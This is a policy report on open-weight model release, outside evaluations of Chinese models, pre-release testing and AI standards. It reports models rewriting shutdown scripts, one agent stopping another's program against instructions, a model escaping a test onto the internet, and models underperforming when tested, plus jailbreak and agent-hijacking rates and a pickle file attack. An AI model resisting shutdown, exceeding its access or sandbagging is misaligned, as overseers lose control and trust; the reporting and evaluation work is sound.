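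Concordia AI and Z.ai disagree with DeepSeek about loss of control. They leave it out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, and say they will add it if such evidence appears. In a November test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script more often without filters, which is a reason to reconsider. The result isn't conclusive, because whoever runs a downloaded model can add new filters.

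DeepSeek seems to have borrowed from this framework as well as from the Shanghai one. Its reasons for publishing weights closely match those in the framework's summary and come in the same order: research, economic innovation, transparency, local control of data and defences that users can adapt. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, although both documents could have drawn on an earlier text.

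### Publishing in stages

A developer can release a model in stages. It can offer the model through an API first, then give the weights to selected researchers, and publish them only if nobody finds a serious problem. Only the last step is irreversible. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, proposes a similar tiered system, in which the results of a risk assessment determine how openly a developer releases a model.

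The earlier stages of a release are useful only if the developer is prepared to stop before publishing the weights. Moonshot announced a date for publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and offered the model through its API for only the twelve days before it. That left outsiders little time to test the model, and Moonshot would have had to break a public promise to stop the release over anything they found. It would be better for developers to base the length of each stage on the testing still to be done and to state in advance which findings would stop the release.

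According to 观察者网, Alibaba and Tencent have said they will reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, to limit the risks of publishing the weights. This may be harder to undo than training the model to refuse, if the model never learns the skill. If the developer only suppresses the skill, further training might bring it back. The developer should therefore try to restore the ability, as an attacker would, then test the model and report the result.

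Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that Xi Jinping, in a speech on international AI development, called for encouraging open source but also for ensuring "security and controllability". A policy like DeepSeek's could satisfy both demands, because it keeps open release as the default and gives the company grounds for exceptions.

### What withholding does to inspection

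Outsiders can check much of DeepSeek's work on a model it publishes. They can download the model and the strongest open-weight model, run the same tests on both and see whether an L1 rating was justified. To check an L2 rating, they would also need results for closed models, which they can usually test only through a filtered API.

If DeepSeek withholds an L3 model, outsiders lose these checks on the model that most needs them. They can send prompts to the online version, but they can't calculate exact probabilities, examine activations or test the model without filters. They can still study DeepSeek's older or weaker models, but those won't have an ability that first appears in the withheld model. If DeepSeek doesn't offer a model at all, it may not publish a model card either, and the public might never learn that the model failed the assessment.

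European regulators might see more. If DeepSeek offered such a model in the EU only through its API, the open source exemption wouldn't apply, and the AI Office could ask for documentation of how DeepSeek trained it. (If the model were in the systemic-risk group, DeepSeek would owe the documentation either way.)

Withholding weights makes a model harder for outsiders to inspect, but that doesn't justify publishing a model that could help cause a catastrophe. A developer can give selected researchers white-box access on its own machines, as some closed developers have begun to do, and let them publish what they find. DeepSeek's policy would be stronger if an L3 rating automatically triggered that kind of access. Outside researchers could then also judge whether the company was right to keep the weights private.

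## What have outside tests of open models found, and should testing come before release?

Anyone can test a model whose weights are public, whether or not its developer agrees. The US government has tested Chinese models this way since 2025. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), depends on voluntary agreements to test unreleased American models, but it can simply download Chinese open-weight models.

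### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

| Model | Released | Results published | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | From January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind the best US model on almost every test |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss and the three DeepSeek models | The best Chinese model so far, but behind the leading US models |
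| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and unnamed US models | Far behind the best US models at hacking |

The first evaluation used 19 benchmarks, some of them private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the largest gaps were in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's models were also less secure. When CAISI tried a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built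 on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

CAISI also measures political censorship, and its results for Kimi K2 Thinking depended on the language of the question. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7% when they were in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the agreement.

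CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by running the downloaded weights on its own cloud servers, without using the developer's API. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. Using its own servers also kept the questions in PortBench, a private CAISI test, away from Z.ai. A developer that receives test questions through its API could keep them and train on them.

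Public weights also let a second body check the first one's findings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and judged it level on narrow hacking tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, the same model CAISI had named. On longer simulated attacks, AISI thought GLM-5.2 was closer to the older Opus 4.5.

By early December, NIST had posted a newer item on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 but had listed no later evaluation of a DeepSeek or Kimi model.

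### Is DeepSeek V4 Pro two months behind or eight?

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. CAISI (2026) put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. A selection of CAISI's results shows where the difference comes from:

| Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
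| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 Pro nearly matches the American models on the first three tests but is far behind on the last three, which did not appear in DeepSeek's technical report. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, whereas CAISI committed to a list before it had the results. Training towards public questions may also explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it, because the hacking challenges come from a public platform.

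To turn such results into a single score, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

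The estimated eight-month lag depends on how CAISI weights the tests. It counts five subjects equally, but V4 Pro's scores in hacking and abstract reasoning come from one test each, so each of those tests counts as much as all three mathematics tests together. Those two scores are also among V4 Pro's weakest, and CAISI estimated the hacking score from only some of the tasks. The weighting is defensible, since every model in the comparison scored at least 90% in mathematics and those tests barely separate them. But someone who cared mainly about science and mathematics could use the same results to argue for a much shorter lag.

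### Which comparisons are fair?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the first evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Hartford, in *the demonization of deepseek*, objected that the report blurs the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to servers in China, and running the weights at home, which sends no data.

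Hartford's distinction is correct and matters a great deal to a company choosing how to use the model. It weakens the test results less, because they concern the model's behaviour. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the censorship persisted when the weights ran locally.

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote significantly less secure code when researchers added irrelevant mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet to programming requests. In one case, vulnerable code became almost 50% more common.

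CAISI's choice of American models for comparison is harder to defend in some tests. In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran GLM-5.2's weights without added filters but tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with their filters on. This fairly reflects what users of each model get, but it can't show which developer better trained its model to refuse. CAISI warns that Z.ai's own API might give different results.

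CAISI tested the American models' abilities on versions with the filters switched off, which the public can't get. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, but it overstates the gap with GLM-5.2 for an attacker. An attacker can use all of GLM-5.2's ability, but only as much of the American models' ability as the filters allow.

Cost comparisons also depend on which models are chosen. In 2025, CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In May 2026, it compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that was neither much weaker on public tests nor much more expensive per token, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI does at least publish results that favour the Chinese developer. It also found that none of the public hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2.

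GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked for working exploits (programs that use a security flaw). CAISI did not test a copy with the refusals removed, although it notes that anyone hosting the model can remove them. Its results therefore show how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts alone, and a capable attacker could do at least that much.

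### Testing Kimi K3 before the weights came out

CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 while it was available only as an online service, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few hacking tests.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is being able to run any code on the target, while the best American models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

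The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network had no defenders, so the result applies to small and poorly protected companies at most. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

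Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, points out that the two institutes did not name the American models, which averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench. The best score in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, dated two weeks earlier, was 57.2%, for Mythos Preview. The institutes must have used stronger models or changed the test, and without the names outsiders can't tell which. Outsiders can rerun only the Kimi K3 half of the comparison, now that its weights are out.

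### Two tests of whether DeepSeek's models resist shutdown

Two Chinese organisations tested whether DeepSeek's models interfere with software meant to switch them off. The organisations tested different models but reported almost the same main figures, so their results are easy to confuse.

| | Fangcun AI | Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|
| Results reported | 27 October 2026 | 25 November 2026 |
| Model | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 |
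| Higher figure | 39%, after a warning that shutdown was imminent | 40%, without the provider's filters |
| Lower figure | 2%, when told explicitly to allow shutdown | 12%, with the provider's filters |

Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes the October test, in which Fangcun, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of the model as an agent. In one evaluation, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions to leave that program alone. The drop from 39% to 2% suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task and would usually accept shutdown when someone made clear that it should.

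DeepSeek paid for the November test. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed and ran the tests, that the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and that DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings. Faisal's *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (2026) reports the 40% figure and adds that Concordia had only black-box access. The model rewrote its shutdown script in staged tests, so neither percentage predicts how often it would do so in ordinary use.

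Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026) reports that Concordia found V4 Pro had little ability to copy itself or deceive its creators. Concordia also judged the August version much safer than the April one, but warned that skilled attackers could get around the safeguards behind that improvement. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the 40% figure is more relevant than the 12% figure to companies that host the model themselves, unless they add their own filters.

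Concordia published its findings 104 days after DeepSeek released the model. Fangcun took about ten days, but by then V4.1 Flash had been the most-used model on OpenRouter for a week and had processed about 33.6 trillion tokens there.

### The American framework and its reported exemption

An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the US government could examine the most capable models before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) gives the examination period as up to 30 days. White House officials went through the framework with technology companies on 4 August but have not published it.

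*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with the policy, who said the vetting would concentrate on top models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open-weight models. Outsiders cannot check how the policy's text defines an open-weight model, or whether that definition includes a model that a developer offers online first and publishes later.

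Accounts also differ on whether the exemption covers Chinese models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes it as covering open models made by US companies. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks it would "seem to include" Chinese ones. Whether Chinese developers are exempt or the framework never applied to them, no account describes a requirement that they submit open models before release. The government instead looks at their models afterwards. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes CAISI under its new name, lists evaluating adversaries' systems for backdoors among the center's tasks.

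### The case for testing first

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that the reasons for government review of closed models also apply to open ones. During cybersecurity testing, for example, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. The reported exemption would then exempt the newer model from review, although publishing the weights does not make it less likely to misbehave. Meta also could not withdraw the model if someone later found a serious fault.

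Reviewers can test an open model as an attacker would have it, with its filters off and its refusals trained away. DeepSeek's policy already calls for tests without filters. Such tests address the common objection that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy's reply to the objection is that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, for instance by fine-tuning them. This is true but not as strong a reply, since the provider of a closed model can refuse the fine-tuning job.

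CAISI found GLM-5.2, an open model, about as good at hacking as a closed model released four months earlier. This is evidence against another possible reason for an exemption, that open models are less capable. If the closed model was dangerous enough to need a review in February, an open model of the same ability probably needed one in June, unless defenders had used the four months to fix the weaknesses it could exploit.

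### The case for scrutiny in the open

On 24 July, more than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories include Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, but not Anthropic. Many signatories sell chips, cloud computing or products built on open models, so they would benefit commercially from the policy they recommend.

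The letter's signatories argue that openness may be one of the most important routes to safety, because many more people can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions".

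MacCarthy and the letter's signatories are closer than they look. MacCarthy calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea", and the letter has no argument against testing a model before publishing it. They would disagree over models that fail the tests. MacCarthy wants those banned, which the signatories would presumably call a restriction.

The letter relies heavily on the history of open source software, where public scrutiny has helped people find and fix flaws. The comparison works for some faults in AI models. If a model writes insecure code or follows planted instructions, the user suffers and has good reason to switch to a corrected version. CrowdStrike's findings and CAISI's hijacking tests are useful to such users even when published months after the release. The comparison fails when the fault is a dangerous ability, because the person running the model may be the attacker, who has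 no reason to install the correction.

Scrutiny after release can't replace testing before release for abilities that could cause severe harm to people other than the user. It can provide most of the testing for faults that mainly affect users. It also checks the developer's claims publicly, which a confidential review wouldn't. Because CAISI could run V4 Pro and publish the results, the public learned that the model was closer to eight months behind than two.

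Testing before release need not delay every model. A reviewer could limit it to models that approach or exceed the strongest open-weight model in a dangerous area, which would exempt most university and start-up releases. The tester would need confidential access to the weights, since even two government institutes could do little through a hosted service when they assessed Kimi K3. The tester would also need time. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 in the 22 days after the model's release, and NIST (2026) published it nine days later.

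Some Chinese developers already choose to test their models before release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai spent the time on a safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Tencent had two outside firms test its Hy4 model before release. Two weeks is less time than CAISI needed for the previous GLM model, but more than American developers of open models would have to give the government if the report of their exemption is accurate.

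### What export controls could and could not do

The industry letter appeared while some US officials were suggesting export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. MacCarthy describes these proposed restrictions as retaliation for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's replies. The officials said Chinese companies had done this without permission.

Export controls are most powerful before an American company publishes a model's weights, when the government could forbid the release or require a licence. In June it used such controls to make Anthropic withdraw two closed models. Once weights are public, the government can't use export controls to retrieve the copies. The controls also have little effect on a Chinese company that publishes from China, because the model is entering the United States rather than leaving it.

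Restrictions on American companies could still make a Chinese model harder to get. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all subject to US law.

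How well a rule for cloud companies would work depends partly on the model's size. Someone with a one-gigabit-per-second home connection could download Kimi K3 in a little over six hours, but most people would have to rent the hardware to run it, so the rule would stop many of them. It would do little to stop people from running a small model that fits on one graphics chip, or to stop a well-funded group with its own machines abroad.

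Enforcement would also require knowing where the models are. In a joint report published on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. A company can fine-tune a model and rename it. The fingerprinting methods used to compare related models could help identify such copies, but only if investigators can examine the suspected model. The committee also warned that ordinary evaluations may miss some of the ways Chinese models behave differently.

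That warning is a reason for more testing, which a broad ban would make harder. American universities and security companies would lose lawful access to the weights they need to look for hidden behaviour, unless the ban exempted research. MacCarthy would rather make safety review a condition of selling any model in the US, open or closed, and negotiate common limits with China. A developer that gives its weights away may not care about selling in the US, but Moonshot and Z.ai also charge for access to their models, so they could lose US sales if they refused review.

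## How do published models and documents become standards?

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when developers should publish the weights of advanced models, so one company could publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous to release. Developers, standards bodies and regulators have since written several sets of relevant rules and guidance. Only some of these build on models and documents that others had published.

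Published work can become a standard through common use, copying between developers, or law. A connection between steps in any of these processes is documented if a participant states it or it appears in an official record, but is inferred if the only evidence is timing or resemblance.

### Common use: the safetensors file format

To publish a model, a developer has to save its weights in a file. Many used to do this with pickle, a feature of the Python programming language that can store almost any object. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and one kind of instruction calls a function named in the file. A legitimate file uses this to rebuild tables of numbers, but an attacker can name the function that runs operating system commands and give it a command that sends the user's passwords to a server. Python runs that command while loading the file, before the user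 has asked the model anything.

This matters a great deal to people who download models from strangers, as outside inspectors often do, but little to a company that opens only its own files. A government laboratory that suspected a foreign model contained something hidden would have to open the file to check.

Hugging Face wrote a format called safetensors to remove the risk. A safetensors file has three parts:

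1. Eight bytes that give the length of the header.
2. The header, a plain-text list of every block of weights, with its name, number format, dimensions and position in the file.
3. The weights themselves, as raw numbers.

None of these parts can make the computer run a function. The loader reads the header, checks it and copies the numbers. For example, a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights at two bytes each must take up 33,554,432 bytes (4,096 × 4,096 × 2). If the start and end positions in the header are any other distance apart, the loader rejects the file.

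Because the header gives every block's position, a tester can also read one block without loading the rest. At two bytes per weight, the LayerNorm weights at the centre of the Solar dispute would take up about 0.8 megabytes of a 200-gigabyte model. A model in this format can still be untrustworthy, because a backdoor trained into the weights consists of ordinary numbers, and some models come with separate Python code that the user has to run.

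According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face's site and others, and tens of thousands of models use it. It joined the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026 (Linux Foundation, *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project*, 2026). The Linux Foundation, the PyTorch Foundation's parent body, now holds the trademark and code repository and is responsible for governance. Hugging Face's two main maintainers stay on the technical steering committee, so the company keeps some influence. In It's FOSS's *PyTorch Foundation Expands Its Open Source AI Portfolio With Helion and Safetensors*, Hugging Face's chief open source officer, Luc Georges, described the aim as a safe format "everywhere by default".

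The wide use of safetensors and its change of governance are both documented. The claim that public sharing caused the spread is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because people need protection from strangers' files only if they exchange files. It is less clear how much the format's merits contributed, because Hugging Face both wrote it and chose the default on its own site, so many developers may have adopted it without comparing the alternatives. Safetensors is a de facto standard, since no formal standards body was involved.

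Facebook and Microsoft announced an earlier exchange format, ONNX, in 2017, and IBM, Huawei, Intel, AMD, Arm and Qualcomm later declared their support. An ONNX file describes the model's calculations as well as its weights, so a model trained with one company's software can run on another's. ONNX joined the Linux Foundation's AI branch in 2019. Agreement among large companies, as well as mass use, can therefore bring a format under shared governance.

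### Copying: one set of red lines in three documents

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published version 2.0 of their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2026. It sets red lines (outcomes too harmful to accept) for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Other developers then adopted these red lines.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
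|---|---|---|
| Z.ai takes over the red and yellow lines, November 2026 | Z.ai and Concordia AI state this in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* | Documented |
| DeepSeek takes over the red lines, December 2026 | Press accounts of a policy that DeepSeek has since removed from its website | Documented, but second-hand |
| DeepSeek works from version 2.0, not an earlier one | Its risk areas match the newer list | Inferred |
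| DeepSeek borrows the idea of comparing a model with closed rivals from Z.ai's document | Similar content a few weeks apart | Inferred, and weak |

The version is inferred from how each text divides up the risks. When the Shanghai AI Laboratory first tested models against its own framework in 2025, it used seven areas, listing self-replication, deception and collusion between AI systems separately. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated those tests in February. DeepSeek's four areas are the list from version 2.0 with the chemical and biological risks combined.

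The link to Z.ai's document is weaker. Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend the most intensive testing and an outside audit for an open-weight model that exceeds the best closed models, standard tests for one that equals them, and lighter measures for one well below them. DeepSeek's tiers follow a similar logic. But both could have drawn on an earlier source, such as the OECD's article *AI openness*, which recommended comparing a release with what people can get by other means.

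Z.ai could copy the thresholds more easily than the safety measures attached to them. For models in the yellow zone, version 2.0 relies on identity checks for users, filters on the API and oversight of where customers use the model. None of these works for downloaded weights, so Concordia AI and Z.ai replaced them with measures that take effect earlier:

- **Green zone:** the developer may publish the weights if the risk is acceptable even for copies that users have stripped of safeguards.
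- **Yellow zone:** the developer releases the model in stages, or gives access only to vetted researchers or for particular uses.
- **Red zone:** the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

They also recommend filtering dangerous material out of the training data, but admit that someone could still give the model the missing information later.

Concordia AI co-wrote version 2.0, co-wrote Z.ai's adaptation and assessed a DeepSeek model under a paid contract, so these cases don't prove that a published framework spreads on its merits. The red lines may have spread through Concordia's working relationships, in which case publication was convenient but perhaps not necessary. Adoption of the same lines by a developer with no connection to Concordia would be much better evidence.

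### What Concordia AI and Z.ai took from published work

In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.ai cite two publications on DeepSeek-R1, its model card and a paper in *Nature*. They use the model to warn that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can still get past a model's refusals. They also cite the *Nature* paper as an example of good practice in peer review.

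Some guidance for open models relies on the Open Source AI Definition and the Model Openness Framework to define openness. It also cites Anthropic's work on filtering training data and an OpenAI study in which researchers fine-tuned open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse to estimate the worst case. These citations document how research from companies that keep their best models closed has helped to shape guidance for open ones. That influence came from published papers and did not require access to GPT's or Claude's weights.

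One example in the guidance is Z.ai's own two-week staged release of GLM-5.3. The example is reasonable, but Z.ai is recommending its own conduct to others, and the source is the company's own statement on social media. If other developers adopt staged release because of this guidance, one company's practice will become a norm without an independent assessment of whether two weeks was long enough.

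### TC260's guidance for open-source developers

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes TC260, China's main cybersecurity standards committee, as the country's most influential AI standards body and finds growing concern in its work about the abuse of open-source models. TC260 has issued an *AI Safety Governance Framework* every year since 2024. The 2025 edition is called 2.0, as is a separate document by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI.

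According to Concordia AI and Z.ai, TC260 wants model providers and open-source communities to develop shared rules for telling users which risks and security responsibilities come with a downloaded model and which uses are prohibited. They credit this guidance to the 2025 edition but cite the 2026 one. An interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) also describes the newest edition as naming prohibited conduct for downloaded models. These warnings would disclose much less than the test results and data descriptions that an outside inspector would want.

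TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists shortcomings of both closed and open models. Outsiders have trouble auditing the safety mechanisms of closed models, and users can't adjust them. With open models, people can remove or weaken the safety mechanisms, and the developer can't repair every copy. TC260 thus recognises the main advantage of published weights for inspection, but only by listing its absence as a shortcoming of closed models.

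The same edition contains some evidence that published findings reach standards committees. A box on unexpected behaviour cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled their shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. TC260 doesn't name the models. Fangcun and Concordia AI's tests of DeepSeek's models can't be the source for the shutdown example, because the results came out in October and November, after TC260 had published. The example of models breaking into real systems resembles the incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. If TC260 meant those incidents, the information came from disclosures about closed models rather than from open weights.

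Companies don't have to follow TC260's framework. But Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in the same interview that regulators can judge companies against it. That may be enough reason for a Chinese developer to comply.

### Law: the EU's code and the missing standards

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirement that the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body wrote at the Commission's request and that the EU has listed in its Official Journal. A regulator who thinks the company does not comply has to show why. This gives companies a strong incentive to follow the standard, even though it is formally voluntary.

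The two bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, do this work through a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. It is badly behind schedule:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI systems |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss the extended deadline |
| May 2026 | The EU postpones its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards aren't ready |
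| October 2026 | The EU lists the first harmonised AI standard |

These dates come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the only finished standard is EN 18286, which covers quality management, or how a company organises its work on high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The other standards were still in development in October.

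None of this covers general-purpose models, the category that includes Kimi, Qwen and Claude. By October the Commission had not requested standards for them. The first listed standard came 41 months after the first request. If the Commission requested standards for general-purpose models in December 2026 and the work took as long, the first would be listed in about May 2030.

Until then, providers have the Code of Practice. The Commission presents it as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard, but European Parliament Research notes that it doesn't carry the presumption of conformity. The Commission can therefore disagree with a signatory without overcoming a legal presumption. The Code will probably shape the eventual standards, because companies will have spent years building their procedures around it.

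### Where the Code's content came from

The Code's documentation form covers many of the facts that developers already put in model cards, such as a model's size, uses and licence. This is weak evidence that model cards influenced the form, since anyone describing a model would include much the same facts.

Commitment 8 of the Code requires providers of systemic-risk models to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from DG CNECT, the Commission department in charge of digital policy, describes how these measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. This part of the Code therefore resembles older practice outside AI more than anything an AI developer published.

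The safety chapter also resembles the policies of closed developers. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea of such a policy in 2023, and the first pilot followed that September. The page lists twelve developers with published policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but no Chinese developers. The Code appeared almost two years after the pilot and requires signatories with systemic-risk models to write a similar document. Its drafters probably learned from the earlier policies, though the order of events alone doesn't prove it.

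Influence in the other direction is easier to document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that any developer can copy. METR states that it drew primarily on the Code and secondarily on companies' published policies. A new developer that starts from this template will adopt both EU guidance and closed developers' practices, possibly without reading the Code or the policies.

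### ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC, the two main global standards bodies, have jointly published several standards and guides on AI:

- **ISO/IEC 42001 (2023):** how an organisation should manage its AI work, including the records it should keep.
- **ISO/IEC 12792 (2025):** the kinds of information about an AI system that different readers may need.
- **ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022):** how to measure the performance of models that sort items into categories.
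- **ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020):** how to test software that contains AI.

The two documents on testing came out before Meta released its first Llama model in 2023, so the current open-weight models can't have influenced them. They also don't include methods for an auditor to measure memorisation or test a model whose refusals someone has removed, problems that open weights have helped researchers study.

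In the documented case, a formal standard influenced the developer, rather than the reverse. For the first stage of their framework, identifying risks, Concordia AI and Z.ai cite ISO 31010, a 2019 standard for risk assessment in any field, and use its advice to take human and organisational factors into account. No AI model's release contributed to that standard.

None of the formal texts described here is documented as relying on a particular open-weight model or public test set. Committees may have used such material without saying so. Standards usually describe procedures in general terms, partly because named models and tests soon go out of date, so the lack of citations is only weak evidence that openness had no effect.

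### Other explanations for the same standards

Disclosure alone does not seem to determine which developers influence standards. Ai2 publishes nearly everything about OLMo, but none of the policies and codes traced here follows its practice. The safety policies of companies with closed models have had a more visible effect.

**Market share** explains some of this. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* attributes the appeal of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 to their being free to use and adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes. This popularity can spread a file format, because everyone who uses the models needs software that can open them. It explains much less about safety practice, where publishing weights is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for setting an example. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek and Mistral, both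 known for open weights, and to xAI. Anthropic, which does not publish its weights, ranked first, partly for its relatively strong transparency and established safety framework.

State strategy best explains TC260's work. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies helped draft the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator uses these yearly updates to keep its influence without issuing new binding laws. The newest edition also lists export controls and technological monopolies by "individual countries" among the risks to the AI supply chain, which testing a model would not have revealed.

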